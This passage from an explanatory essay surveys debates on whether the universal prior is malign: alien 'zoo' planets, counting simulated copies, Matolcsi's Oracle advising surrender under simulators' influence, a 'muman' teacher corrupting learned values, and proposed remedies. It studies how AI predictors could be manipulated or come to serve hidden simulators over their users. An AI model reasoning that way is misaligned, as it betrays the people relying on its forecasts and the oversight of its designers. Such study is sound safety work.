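Zoos also solve the aliens' problem with accuracy. A real planet follows the laws of physics without anyone having to calculate them, so its records should have much the same statistics as those from natural planets. But each zoo uses up a planet. Whether zoos could greatly outnumber natural planets with inductors depends on how rare such natural planets are and how many civilizations would use their galaxies for zoos.

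For the same reason, Kosoy's challenge to Christiano does not apply to this attack. The malign hypothesis describes a single universe, ours, without adding a second one to our physics. It differs from the intended hypothesis only in which planet it places the predictor on.

### Whether a trillion copies outweigh one original

Suppose the aliens run a trillion zoos with our inductor's exact history, and there is one original. If every copy counts equally, the odds that the inductor is in a zoo are a trillion to one. Since log₂ 10^12 is about 39.9, the aliens lead by about 40 bits, which is 10 more than Christiano's requirement allows. With a billion copies, they would lead by almost exactly the 30 bits it allows.

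Whether copies count at all is an old puzzle. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a person who is a computer program and is copied. If one copy will see red and the other green, it seems natural to expect each colour with probability one half. He then asks whether two copies of the same program have twice as much experience as one, or only the same experience.

Wei Dai, an early proponent of applying universal induction to questions about observers, thinks a trillion copies would overwhelm the original even when a predictor weighs everything by description length. Cole Wyeth quotes his argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Two universes have the same laws but different starting conditions. One contains the predictor's planet. The other contains a civilization that has built a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of that planet,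 with hidden nanobots. The lengths of the two programs are

- for the original: the laws, plus the first universe's starting conditions, plus a pointer to the planet;
- for one reconstruction: the laws, plus the second universe's starting conditions, plus a pointer to that reconstruction.

The civilization, its technology and its plan all develop from the starting conditions, so the second program doesn't have to describe them. Dai concludes that the two programs are about equally long, so each of the trillion reconstructions has about as much weight as the original. He allows that some civilizations may never try this, but expects the number of copies to more than make up for that.

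Wyeth accepts that Christiano's argument isn't obviously flawed but rejects this multiplication. In the discussion under his post, he says that a civilization running a trillion simulations of someone certainly doesn't gain a factor of a trillion over a civilization running one. A program that reads the data from one simulation needs a pointer to that simulation, and picking one out of a trillion takes about 40 bits. Each of the roughly 2^40 simulations therefore gets about 2^(−40) of the weight that a single one would have had, so the total stays the same.

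Hal Finney, a computer scientist who combined the universal prior with a theory of observers, took the opposite view. In *Summary of UDASSA*, he defines the weight of an observer's experience as the fraction of all possible programs that produce it. This definition "inherently requires that 'copies count', even exact copies", because more programs produce the experience when there are more copies of it.

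Either claim can be true, depending on how long the addresses are. Suppose that 150 bits are enough to specify any place in a certain universe directly. A trillion zoos scattered across it have a total weight of about 2^(−110), compared with 2^(−150) for one of them, so the weight grows in proportion to the number of copies. Suppose the aliens also have one copy in a conspicuous place with a 100-bit address. That copy alone has about a thousand times the weight of all the scattered ones combined, so the trillion add almost nothing to the total. Wyeth's claim therefore fits attackers who already occupy the places that are easiest to describe, while Finney's fits Taylor's zoos, which are spread over ordinary planets.

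Taylor assumes that the aliens exist, but an inductor might assign this a probability of only one in a thousand. The table uses this figure, with a trillion zoos and one original if the aliens exist and only the original if they don't.

| Rule | Odds that the inductor is in a zoo |
|---|---|
| Every copy in every possible world counts equally | About a billion to 1 |
| Each world's probability is divided equally among its copies | About 1 to 1,000 |
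| Copies count by length of address, and all addresses are equally long | About a billion to 1 |
| Copies count by length of address, and the original's is 40 bits shorter | About 1 to 1,000 |
| The number of copies makes no difference | No odds, because the rule doesn't place the inductor on one planet |

Philosophers call the rule in the first row, which favours worlds that contain many observers in one's own position, the self-indication assumption. The second row follows Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, which says that one should reason as if one were a random observer from the world's actual population, here taken to be the inductors with our record. If the aliens' existence is doubtful, Taylor needs the self-indication assumption or addresses of roughly equal length. If the inductor is nearly certain that they exist, self-sampling is enough. Wyeth needs both a rule based on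 description length and longer addresses for the additional copies than for the first copy.

The description-length rule follows naturally from universal induction, but it has an odd consequence: someone who could be either of two people with identical experiences should expect to be the one whose location is easier to describe. Anyone who finds that absurd has less reason to accept Wyeth's answer, and would then need another way to stop Taylor's aliens from winning by numbers alone.

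The attack might weaken over time, because a simulation loses its weight once it departs from the true record. Wyeth argues that a predictor should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation in which somebody intervenes. The moments worth intervening in have short descriptions, and few moments do. Fewer than 2^20 moments have a description shorter than 20 bits, which is less than one in a million of the first 2^40. He concedes that this protection develops very slowly, so the possibility of intervention could affect the predictor for many years, especially around important moments.

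Dai replies that once an intervention is over, the simulators can shut that simulation down and use its resources to start another, copied from one in which no intervention has happened yet. The supply of copies that match the record would then never run low. This works for simulations, but zoo planets are harder to reset.

The fifth row describes Kosoy's theory, in which a world either runs the predictor on a given history or doesn't, so the aliens gain nothing by building more zoos. Her requirement that histories be continuous doesn't exclude zoos, since an inductor on a zoo planet has really received every earlier observation. A world containing the original and at least one zoo runs the predictor both on our record followed by the thinker's true words and on our record followed by the aliens' message.

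The people who built the inductor asked which of these it will receive, and in such a world the answer is both. Kosoy told Christiano that her theory has no subjective expectations, only a rule for evaluating policies. That rule may be good enough for an agent, but it doesn't supply the forecast that Taylor's users wanted. They would have to ask what the person in the room on the natural Earth will say, which requires a definition of the natural Earth. Physicalism thus stops the aliens from winning simply by being more numerous, but the users must still specify which planet they mean.

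### The attack without a universal prior

David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, completes the move away from Christiano's original setting. He imagines a superintelligent machine, the Oracle, that honestly tries to predict what people will observe after each decision they might make. Humanity is in a dispute with a neighbouring alien civilization. Human leaders ask the Oracle how likely it is that the President, ten years from now, will approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they accept the aliens' territorial demands.

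By any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the demands are unreasonable. But the Oracle considers that it may be in a simulation. A simulation containing only the Oracle and its observations would take little computation. Other civilizations might run millions of them for every real Oracle that faces such a decision, to influence real Oracles that reason this way. The Oracle works out what simulators probably want and concludes that their values are more often like the aliens' than like humanity's. It therefore expects them to show it a satisfied President if it recommends concessions and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war. It makes those predictions, and humanity gives in.

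Some invented numbers show how many simulations this takes. Suppose that without interference the President would approve of a war with a probability of 90 per cent and of concessions with a probability of 20 per cent. Let r be the share of the Oracle's copies that are in rigged simulations. Its forecasts are then

- approval after war: 0.9 × (1 − r);
- approval after concessions: 0.2 × (1 − r) + r.

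If r is 10 per cent, the forecasts are 81 and 28 per cent, and the Oracle still gives the right advice. The advice becomes wrong once r passes about 41 per cent. When r is 50 per cent, the forecasts are 45 and 60 per cent.

Simulators may also disagree. One commenter on Matolcsi's post suggested that humanity, after winning, might run its own simulations to counteract the others' influence on the Oracle. But if almost all copies are in rigged simulations, a small imbalance is enough to tip the forecasts. With 52 per cent rigged in favour of concessions, 47 per cent in favour of war and 1 per cent honest, the forecasts are about 48 per cent for war and 52 per cent for concessions. Matolcsi adds that simulators with quite different values share at least one interest, which is for people to hand power to an AI whose job is to work out what the simulators want and to serve them.

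This argument doesn't involve the universal prior. Matolcsi thinks that prior becomes relevant only in an infinite universe, where there are infinitely many simulated Oracles and infinitely many real ones, so comparing their numbers makes no sense. Some measure then has to weight each moment, and the universal prior does this by description length. Simulators can now win with a single simulation, rather than many, if they run it in a place that is very easy to describe. He considers the two arguments otherwise identical.

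Sceptics ask whether life could arise in tiny universes, whether their inhabitants could control the simplest locations, and how anyone could reason about an uncomputable predictor. Matolcsi replies that these questions matter little, because the argument can rely instead on simulators in universes like ours who run more simulations. In a comment on the post, before he changed his mind about Christiano's argument, Wyeth called this a correct generalization. He liked that it showed how little the argument relied on reliable calculations of description length, though he took that as a reason to doubt both versions.

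The fallback argument depends on a rule for counting copies, which the original argument didn't need, so someone who rejects that rule can resist the fallback. Matolcsi's two arguments support each other when either simple locations or large numbers give simulators an advantage, but neither would apply to a predictor that ignored both simplicity of location and number of copies. Matolcsi also says that training wouldn't produce an Oracle like his, and that probably none of this matters in practice in the near future.

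### What embeddedness could do for the Oracle

The Oracle already models itself as a machine in a world, and its argument starts from the observation that somebody could be running it. A theory of reflection would help it reason more precisely about how its forecasts affect the world, including how simulators would respond to them, but it wouldn't remove any of the argument's premises.

Its argument also doesn't depend on any bridge rule in its hypotheses. The simulators' advantage comes from the number of simulations, so shortening the intended hypothesis by 150 bits would not reduce it.

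The Oracle is still Cartesian in one respect, because it predicts what it will observe. Matolcsi illustrates this with a farmer whose planet the humans have just surrendered. The farmer protests that nobody would simulate a destitute farmer's life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed outside the one sentence it had just heard. The two assign different probabilities to being in a simulation because the simulations that take the least computation need to include only the Oracle's own observations.

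Kosoy's version of embeddedness might make a difference here. If the leaders asked about the President, and the Oracle's hypotheses described a world in which the President is a person, then simulations without a President would be irrelevant to the answer. If the agreement theorem that Kosoy conjectures holds, the Oracle and the humans would also have the same beliefs about the world they share.

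Matolcsi considers an Oracle that takes the humans' existence for granted and finds that it is still exploitable. Simulators would have to include everyone on Earth, which takes much more compute than simulating one machine. But many pivotal decisions will probably come before a civilization has spread far beyond its home planet, and the simulators may stand to gain the future of a whole universe. Suppose that a full simulation of Earth takes a billion times as much compute as a simulation of the Oracle alone. With a fixed amount of compute, the simulators could then run only a billionth as many, a loss of about 30 bits. That would defeat simulators with enough compute for a million Oracle-only simulations per real Oracle, but not those with enough for a billion billion.

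People who agreed with the Oracle that they were probably in a simulation might still not be protected from the attack. They might follow the Oracle's advice willingly, since they would also want the simulators to treat them well. Matolcsi thinks the larger mistake was to ask the Oracle for probabilities at all, because the same decision matters far more in the real world than in a simulation.

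## The view that attackers have little advantage in the first place

Kosoy, Christiano and Taylor all think malign hypotheses are a serious problem for an ordinary universal inductor, but they disagree about how to solve it. Some sceptics doubt that the problem is serious. If a malign hypothesis has only a small advantage even when the intended hypothesis must include its full bridge rule, embedding the predictor can remove only that small advantage, and a confidence threshold might be enough by itself.

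In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth concedes more to the other side than most sceptics do. He accepts that universal induction goes wrong by not expecting to run on a computer, and that this gives attackers an opportunity, but he still guesses that the universal prior isn't malign in practice.

### Predictoria and Adversaria

In Wyeth's terms, Predictoria is the universe where somebody predicts with the universal prior, and Adversaria is another simple, computable universe, whose inhabitants want to influence Predictoria. They simulate many simple universes from the point of view of important decision-makers, and right after a decision they may pause a simulation and change what happens next. The people of Predictoria can't tell whether they live in the original or in a simulation, so they have to consider what the simulators might do.

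Wei Dai estimates that a simulated Predictoria takes about as many bits to specify as the real one, but this assumes that Adversaria and Predictoria have the same laws. If Adversaria has different laws, the malign hypothesis has to include them, while the intended hypothesis needs a longer pointer to the predictor. Wyeth therefore reduces the problem to whether describing Adversaria's laws takes more bits than pointing to our planet and our predictor.

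Wyeth at first thought this comparison couldn't favour the attackers, because they have to specify the planet too. He changed his mind when he realised that Adversaria would target only decision-makers. Universal induction needs bits to specify that the sensors belong to a robot or a brain, since a stream of observations might also come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust. Wyeth compares this to telling a Cartesian dualist that it's surprising to be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the universe and takes a personal interest in the dualist. He used to expect universal induction to reject such reasoning as needlessly complicated. He now thinks it gives the reasoning more weight than we might, because it assigns a low prior probability to its observations coming from inside a robot.

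But he also argues that the attackers can't save many more bits than it takes to describe their own universe. Adversaria's laws produce intelligent life that spreads everywhere, so a description of those laws is already most of a description of intelligence. An honest program could include the laws only as a definition of intelligence, run them to produce an example, and then search Predictoria for something similar.

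This puts a ceiling on one term in the earlier count of bits. There, B was the cost of the bridge rule apart from the choice of a particular inductor, W − W′ was the saving from the influence update, and A and S were the costs of the attackers' universe and of the rule for reading their output. If the honest program's search takes c bits, B can't exceed A + c, and so

lead = B + W − W′ − A − S ≤ c + W − W′ − S.

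The bits needed to specify the attackers' universe no longer appear in the comparison. With Xu's guesses of 30 to 40 bits for W − W′ and 16 bits for S, the malign hypothesis leads by at most c plus 14 to 24 bits. If c were no more than 6 bits, the lead would meet Christiano's requirement of being below 30 bits while the predictor still had its bridge rule.

However, c may be large. The honest program has to recognize a counterpart, under Predictoria's laws, of something that evolved under different laws, and then find where that counterpart receives its observations. Adversaria's inhabitants could do both, and asking them might take very few bits, but a program that relies on their judgement to find the predictor is the malign hypothesis itself. Nobody has proved anything about the size of c, and Wyeth and Hutter's theorems are about learning and don't address attackers.

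The ceiling limits how much a predictor gains from losing its bridge rule. It gives no extra protection to a predictor that already lacks one, since B is zero in that case.

### What Adversaria would need

Wyeth lists the conditions that the attack depends on. Adversaria has to

- be computationally simple;
- evolve intelligent life, because a program that spelled out what intelligence is could use the definition to point straight at the predictor;
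- evolve it fairly quickly, because a rule that reads the output at a very late time may be long (a point he credits to Abram Demski);
- contain beings who care a great deal about universes they can never physically affect, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake;
- give them a lot of computing power;
- perhaps let them coordinate with attackers in other universes.

Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, or the attackers will need far more simulations to include it. Its inhabitants must also be able to work out, at least roughly, what the attackers in Adversaria want.

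The list is less damaging than it looks, because bits grow only with the logarithm of improbability. A already includes the bits needed to specify Adversaria's laws. If each of the other seven conditions had an independent one-in-ten chance of holding, together they would add about 23 bits. That would wipe out most or all of a lead of 14 to 24 bits, but would leave about 77 bits of a 100-bit lead.

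Demski's point about late times may be only a minor problem for the attackers, since a program can specify an enormous round number in a few bits. Coordination could be harder. A commenter objected that being in a simulation reveals nothing about what the simulators want, because a simulation is compatible with any observations. Wyeth replied that if there were only one Adversaria, universal induction would predict its values, though they might be hard to work out in practice. If there were many that failed to coordinate, their values might still have enough in common to shift predictions in the same direction.

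Most of these conditions would also protect an embedded predictor, because they concern what the attackers can and want to do. The condition about late times is an exception, since it matters only if a rule has to read the attackers' output at a particular moment.

### A direct route to important decisions

Christiano has acknowledged that the best honest rival to a malign hypothesis may be a program that searches for important strings that somebody is using the universal prior to predict. Michael Cohen replied that this program probably beats the malign hypothesis. It would draw strings from the universal prior but keep only those that matter to decision-makers in important worlds, so it would get both the anthropic and the influence update without simulating a civilization that wants anything from the predictor.

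Cohen didn't know how to write such a program, but he expected it to be short because the idea behind it is fairly simple. The attackers also have to divide their effort among all the important strings, so the cost of singling out our camera's string cancels. What remains is whether it takes fewer bits to specify "strings that matter to important decisions" or "strings that some civilizations choose to broadcast". He gave rough guesses, in bits:

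| Item | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with goals emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to broadcast important strings | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate at some point | 5 | 1–12 |
| All five steps of the attack | 96 | 47–277 |
| The direct program | 30 | 18–100 |

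The totals for the attack add up the rows above. Cohen gave each range a 50% chance of containing the figure he would settle on after an hour's work. On his best guesses, the direct program needs 66 fewer bits than the attack. He later lowered the 40-bit estimate to 25, which reduces the difference to 51. But if every step of the attack were at the low end of its original range and the direct program needed 100 bits, the attack would need 53 fewer bits than the direct program.

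Christiano pointed out that 15 and 5 bits together mean that only about one civilization in a million makes the attempt, which he found surprisingly low, though not indefensible. He objected more strongly to the first three rows. A program can search many universes for some conspicuous pattern, instead of picking one universe and relying on its inhabitants to guess where the output is. Civilizations that expect such searches can produce the pattern on purpose. He thought it extremely likely that some such pattern is easier to specify than an important prediction.

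Cohen agreed that this would help the attackers a good deal, but his first impression was that the two searches differed by only 8 to 15 bits. If he is right, the attackers gain at most 15 bits from the easier search and still lose some bits to the decisions to broadcast and deviate. Their lead would then be well under 30 bits, and a confidence threshold might protect even a Cartesian predictor. This is the best case for the sceptics, but it depends on guesses about the lengths of two programs that nobody has written.

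An embedded predictor that knows it is an inductor doesn't need Cohen's program for the anthropic update. A short definition of an important decision might still help it, by letting the intended hypothesis make the influence update too. If Cohen's figure of 30 bits is about right, it also weakens Christiano's objection to Kosoy, because an honest hypothesis could save nearly as many bits as the attackers save through their skill at finding influential predictors.

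### Whether attackers know where to write

Cohen also raised a more radical objection. In his set-up, the attackers' universe exists on a Turing machine's work tapes, which serve as its scratch memory, while the predictions come from a separate output tape. The instructions for the output tape don't affect anything the inhabitants observe.

In his example, the machine has ten internal states and reads one bit from each of two work tapes and an input tape, which gives 10 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 80 possible situations. In each, the machine may write a 0, write a 1 or write nothing. If all three are equally likely, so are all 3^80 sets of output instructions, and picking the right one takes about 127 bits. Intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants pick it, because they have no evidence to reason from. For every machine, there is another equally likely machine that writes 0 wherever the first writes 1,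 so agents who only wanted the next output bit to be a 1 would have no reason to prefer one action over another.

Christiano replied that the attackers want to influence a specific prediction. Suppose the predictor has seen 0101 and they want it to expect a 1 next. They write 01011 into their universe, using one frequency of light for 1 and another for 0. A machine that reads the frequencies as they hoped outputs 01011. A machine that reads them the other way round outputs 10100, which contradicts the predictor's first observation, so it loses all its weight. The attackers don't have to know which code a machine uses, because the predictor's observations eliminate the machines that use the wrong one, and the rest predict a 1.

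This seems to answer the symmetry argument. The attackers and the camera both have to write somewhere that a short rule might read, but only the attackers choose the place with such rules in mind. Christiano illustrated this with figures he called arbitrary. If one reading rule in 2^1000 picks out the camera and one in 2^600 picks out the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control, the attackers gain 400 bits. He granted that the camera benefits from coming earlier in history, when there is less else to read, but he considered this a small effect.

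Cohen also questioned whether sensible agents would attempt this. Christiano had suggested that a civilization could act on the plan with a probability of 1 per cent, which cuts its expected costs by a factor of 100 and lengthens the hypothesis by only about 7 bits. Cohen compared this to buying a 1 per cent chance of a $100 pair of shoes for $1, which doesn't make the shoes better value.

Christiano answered that influence isn't proportional to weight. If the attackers have 1,000 times the weight of the intended hypothesis, they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction, and halving their weight still leaves them with 99.8 per cent. This reply works only if the attackers start far ahead. If the two hypotheses had equal weight, halving the attackers' weight would cut their share from a half to a third. So Christiano can't show that the attackers have a large lead by arguing that half-hearted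 attempts lose little influence.

The attackers' ignorance of the output tape would protect only predictors whose hypotheses need a bridge rule for reading bits, such as the inductors built on reflective oracles. Kosoy's theory has no bridge rule and no output tape for the attackers to find, so they only have to run the predictor's program on the right observations.

### Reasoning about a prior that nobody can run

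Nobody inside a computable universe can run the universal prior, so attackers there can study only computable methods that resemble it. nostalgebraist sees two difficulties in this.

Attackers might simulate another universe to see what a predictor there will conclude. But the simulated predictor is running many programs, including the one that contains the attackers, which contains the simulation, and so on. Each level runs more slowly than the one above it. By the time the simulated predictor reads the attackers' message, their chance to write it has long passed. Also, a practical predictor needs answers in a reasonable time, so it would favor fast programs and give little weight to one that simulates a whole universe before it outputs anything.

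The attackers can therefore influence a prior, but they can't calculate it. They can calculate how practical predictors behave, but they can't influence those predictors. To succeed, they would need to understand a method of prediction well enough to steer it while using less computing power than the method itself. nostalgebraist complained that nobody had shown this to be possible.

A commenter replied that predicting a system without fully simulating it is commonplace, because algorithms for the same task differ enormously in efficiency. For example, if a government chooses among ten experts, one of them can guess what the government will look for without building a copy of it and the other nine experts. A chess program can plan well by assuming that both sides will move at random beyond a certain depth.

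nostalgebraist answered that small errors can matter more when a system refers to itself. The approximate prior inside the attackers' universe contains a coarser one, which contains a coarser one still, and nobody knows whether the series settles down. Engineers face a similar difficulty with the thin layer of slow air around an aeroplane's wing, since leaving it out gives the wrong answer about the whole flow, however thin it is. The commenter conceded that Christiano's argument would fail if the problem were of this kind, but thought it probably wasn't.

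In 2022, Charlie Steiner suggested a way for attackers to avoid the nested simulations. The attackers simulate a universe that is computable except for a device that answers questions about the universal prior. They stop the simulation when somebody is about to use the device for the first time, note the observations that person will feed into it, and write those observations in their own universe, followed by the continuation they want. To continue the simulation after the device has answered, they can guess its answer, which adds one bit to the length of their program for each bit of the answer. Other programs can't predict the answer either, so they need the same number of extra bits. If the attackers' program is already the shortest that fits the observations, they largely control the answer and don't need to guess.

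Steiner's method seems to work against the idealized predictor, whose main protection had been its uncomputability. An embedded predictor built from ordinary matter lacks that protection because it is computable, so attackers in a universe with enough computing power could run it.

The objection about speed applies to real predictors, with or without bridge rules. But a limit on running time removes more than attackers. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter defended a version of universal induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, noting that it keeps an error bound relative to every program it includes. Another replied that the time limit usually also excludes programs that simulate our own universe, because they take so much computation. The best remaining program might be an efficient predictor with goals of its own, which could choose when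 to make its few mistakes.

### How many others consult the inductor

Steiner at first suspected that the attack would fail, because the complicated worlds that attackers might target would far outnumber the simple worlds that could produce attackers. He then estimated the lengths of the hypotheses, and the result surprised him.

A person who receives 10 million bits per second for 80 years has about 10^16 bits of observations to explain. Listing the state of the roughly 10^51 electrons on Earth would take far more bits, so a hypothesis has to start from something simpler. Steiner thought the laws and starting state of the universe might take a few hundred bits, and the design of a simple computer less than a few thousand. He put the design of a human being at about 10^8 bits of functional DNA. The hypothesis then needs a code that picks out this particular computer from others of the same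 design.

The malign hypothesis needs a universe with plenty of computing power and obvious places to write, a rule for reading those places, and a code that identifies whose observations to continue. Steiner judged the universes about equally complex and thought the attackers had a slight advantage in the reading rules. Most of the difference is in the codes, because the attackers' code only has to distinguish the computer from others that also use universal induction.

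If a fraction f of the computers with this design consult a universal inductor, the attackers save log₂(1/f) bits. The saving is zero if all of them do, about 20 bits if one in a million does, and the whole length of the code if only one ever does. Steiner concluded that the inductor is probably safe in the first case and untrustworthy in the last. He added that the first person in a universe to find such a device and use it for a momentous decision would be an easy target, even if many others used one later.

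The codes could be extremely long. A commenter estimated that a few hundred bits could specify any of the 10^185 smallest meaningful volumes in the observable universe. Steiner replied that in a quantum universe one also has to specify the branch, which can take far more bits. But long codes don't by themselves favour the attackers, because the attackers' saving depends only on f. If somebody decides to consult an inductor, near-copies of them in a vast number of similar branches probably do the same, so f need not be tiny.

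Steiner was about 85 per cent confident that the prior is malign but that this isn't a big deal. Nobody has a device that computes the prior, and practical approximations ignore programs they can't run. Reasoning about the attackers in outline wouldn't help them much either, because beings in a simple universe needn't have simple desires, as our own universe shows. He allowed for exceptions, such as a device connected to a bomb that would destroy the universe if the device output a 1. One could then guess that most attackers would prefer a 0.

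His estimate counts against the view that embeddedness alone is enough. He holds that picking out the right computer is sufficient to locate the observer, and that only a predictor that pretends to be Cartesian needs further bridging rules. His hypotheses therefore already leave out much of what embeddedness is supposed to remove, yet by his estimate the attackers still win when use of the inductor is rare and important. Only a theory like Kosoy's, which doesn't penalize hypotheses for the code either, would remove that advantage. His reassurance about practice applies to any predictor too weak to work out what the attackers would do, whether or not it is embedded.

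### How quickly the suspicion fades

Wyeth also expects the attackers' advantage to shrink over time, as pivotal moments become rarer and pass without interference, though this could be slow. Suppose, for illustration, that a malign hypothesis gives each pivotal moment a 1 per cent chance of interference. Every such moment that passes normally lowers the hypothesis's weight by about 0.0145 bits, so its weight halves after 69 moments. A lead of 10 bits would last for about 700 pivotal moments, and one of 100 bits for about 7,000. As pivotal moments become rarer, the attackers have fewer chances to do harm, but the predictor also gets less evidence that they aren't there.

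The evidence counts more strongly against promises than against threats. If the attackers promise a reward for some action, the predictor can take the action and see whether the reward arrives. A threat can stay credible for longer because a predictor that obeys it never tests it. A commenter pointed out that the predictor may discover even a broken promise too late, if it had to hand over power to earn the reward. Embedded and Cartesian predictors can both learn from uneventful moments, but neither can learn from them about attackers who are waiting for a single later occasion.

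## Judging policies by their consequences

Christiano's preferred remedy doesn't depend on how far ahead the attackers are. He told Kosoy that only a decision-theoretic approach had any hope of ruling them out. He meant an agent that has a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. It uses induction only to learn how its decisions are connected with outcomes. Something like the universal prior still determines how much each possible world counts, but the agent's own experiences no longer have special importance. Malign hypotheses may then dominate its predictions of what it will see next without dominating its choices.

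### A million copies and one original

Suppose a group of simulators wants an agent to hand over its planet's resources, and the agent must decide whether to comply. One original agent and a million simulated copies have the same observations, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be any of them. If the original refuses, the outcome is better by 1,000 units. A copy's answer changes nothing of value, because the simulators switch the copy off once it has answered.

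The probability that the agent is a copy is 1,000,000/1,000,001, or about 99.9999 per cent. Refusing still has a higher expected utility than complying, at 1,000/1,000,001 compared with zero. With a billion copies the difference would be a thousand times smaller, but refusing would still be better.

Now suppose the agent cares only about its own rewards. Its users give the original a reward of 1,000 for refusing, and the simulators give each copy a reward of 1 for complying.

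| What the agent maximizes | Expected value of refusing | Expected value of complying |
|---|---|---|
| The value of what happens in the world | 0.001 | 0 |
| Its own rewards | 0.001 | 0.999999 |

The second agent complies, and would continue to do so until its users offered more than a million. Both agents believe they are almost certainly in a simulation. They choose differently because the second agent values a simulated reward as much as a real one, while the first values only what the original can affect.

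This bears on an idea Taylor considered in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, of giving more weight to inductors whose decisions influence a large part of the universe. A designer would have to know in advance which parts matter. If the measure of importance overrated some worthless region of space, aliens could increase their zoo planets' weight by giving them access to that region. A commenter replied that nobody needs to define such a measure by hand, because an agent with the correct utility function will already behave as if it were the copy with the most impact. With such an agent, singling out important decisions works against the attackers, because the more important the decision, the more the original's choice is worth and the more copies they would need to outweigh it.

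The rule doesn't make prior weights irrelevant, though, because simulators can offer something that the agent really values. Let V be the value of refusing in the original's world, v the total value that the simulators would create in their own universe in return for compliance, and w the weight of their universe divided by the weight of the original's. The agent refuses if

V > w × v.

If V is 1,000 and the simulators' universe is 10 bits ahead, w is 1,024 and an offer worth one unit is just enough to make the agent comply. If it is 100 bits ahead, a tiny fraction of a unit is enough. An early reply to Christiano's argument stated the general condition that ordinary hypotheses determine what the agent does, despite their lower probability, as long as the agent's choices make much less difference to its utility in the simulations than outside them.

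Christiano's rule is also a rule for agents, and it doesn't fix prediction. Taylor's users and Matolcsi's leaders both wanted forecasts, and a forecast of what the predictor will observe still goes wrong if most of the weight is on malign hypotheses. Christiano accepted this and said that anyone who wanted induction to work as a component of reasoning, not just as a step towards maximizing utility, would need a different approach.

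### Whether physicalism already contains the rule

Kosoy answered that infra-Bayesian physicalism more or less does what Christiano asked for. She called it a formal version of updateless decision theory, with some extra detail about what the utility function applies to. Before it observes anything, an updateless agent works out which policy gives the best results across all the situations it might face, and then follows that policy.

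The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor of people's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Once you have seen tails, paying just loses $100. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

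Kosoy and Appel introduced physicalism in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* as both a "new formal decision theory" and a theory of induction. Kosoy (2023) adds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that physicalism doesn't really have an update rule. This raises the question of whether such an agent is protected from malign hypotheses by being embedded or by how it makes decisions.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP, before physicalism was published, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism on its own solves counterfactual mugging and the other problems that led people to invent updateless decision theory. An agent can therefore evaluate its policies updatelessly while its hypotheses still contain bridge rules.

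Kosoy and Appel's selfish physicalist, which values its own pleasant experiences, is the opposite case. It has no bridge rules, it judges whole policies, and simulators gain nothing by running a million copies of it. But if the simulators' universe has 1,024 times the weight of the original agent's, a pleasant experience there counts 1,024 times as much, and the agent will probably comply. Neither embeddedness nor updateless evaluation protects an agent that values something simulators can easily produce.

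So most of the protection in the example comes from the decision rule together with a utility function that simulators can't satisfy with few resources. Embeddedness still contributes, because AIXI cannot use Christiano's rule as it stands, since its utility depends only on what it observes. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy gives the number of people with malaria as an example of something an agent might care about without observing it directly. To care about that number, an agent needs hypotheses that describe a world and knowledge of which events in that world depend on its policy, and physicalism provides both.

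Christiano thought that any sensible version of his rule would handle embeddedness too, though one might prefer to say that the decision theory was solving embeddedness internally. This seems right as far as bridge rules go. An agent that adds up the consequences of its policy wherever the policy has effects doesn't have to work out which of those places it occupies, so a conspicuous location no longer gives attackers an advantage.

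### An agent that has to learn its utility function

The example assumed that the agent already knew what was valuable. Nobody can write down a utility function that covers everything people care about, so most proposals have the agent learn it from a person. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the agent observes a teacher's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it.

Learning goals from a teacher gives the attackers another way to influence the agent, because its estimate of those goals depends on predictions about the teacher. Attackers who can corrupt those predictions can corrupt the utility function. Taylor agreed that inverse reinforcement learning only moves the problem to another level. Christiano said that an agent that learned its utility function from a human would be vulnerable again, with or without bridge rules, and Kosoy also accepts the difficulty.

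The early reply to Christiano gave the example of a distant superintelligence, called Mu, that simulates an AI learning from a human. Under Mu's hypothesis, the teacher is really a "muman", a being that wants what Mu wants and behaves like a human only to take over the learning process. Every observation so far fits both a human and a muman. An AI that gives Mu's hypothesis most of the weight will conclude that it ought to serve Mu, however carefully it considers the consequences of its actions.

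In the earlier inequality, the agent's own fixed utility function determined v. But if each hypothesis comes with its own teacher and the agent adopts that teacher's utility function, the attackers can make v as large as they like by simulating a teacher who cares enormously about one decision. The designer could prevent this by putting every teacher's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. But then each hypothesis would have about the same amount at stake, so the one with the most weight would tend to determine the decision. A malign hypothesis that is 10 bits ahead has 1,024 times the weight of the intended one.

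One participant in that discussion asked why the AI couldn't act as if it were outside any simulation. Mu would corrupt the simulated AIs, but the real one would learn the correct goals. But the designer would have to define formally which hypotheses to ignore, and Taylor's zoo planets show how hard it is to tell natural situations from arranged ones.

The commenter on Taylor's post suggested a partial solution. Attackers presumably plan to deviate late, so for some time their hypothesis and the intended one agree about what the teacher will do. The agent could heavily discount any period in which the hypotheses disagree and learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve before then. It would learn instrumental goals, such as staying safe or gathering resources, but not what the teacher ultimately wants them for. Taylor thought this was a decent approach if people were satisfied with instrumental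 goals and used the resulting system to help build a better one.

### Finding the user inside each hypothesis

Kosoy proposes inferring the user's values from the hypotheses themselves. She first called this method PreDCA, for precursor detection, classification and assistance. It uses physicalism to determine which programs a hypothetical world runs, then a further test to determine which of those programs are agents and what they want. A precursor of the AI is an agent that could have prevented the AI's program from running.

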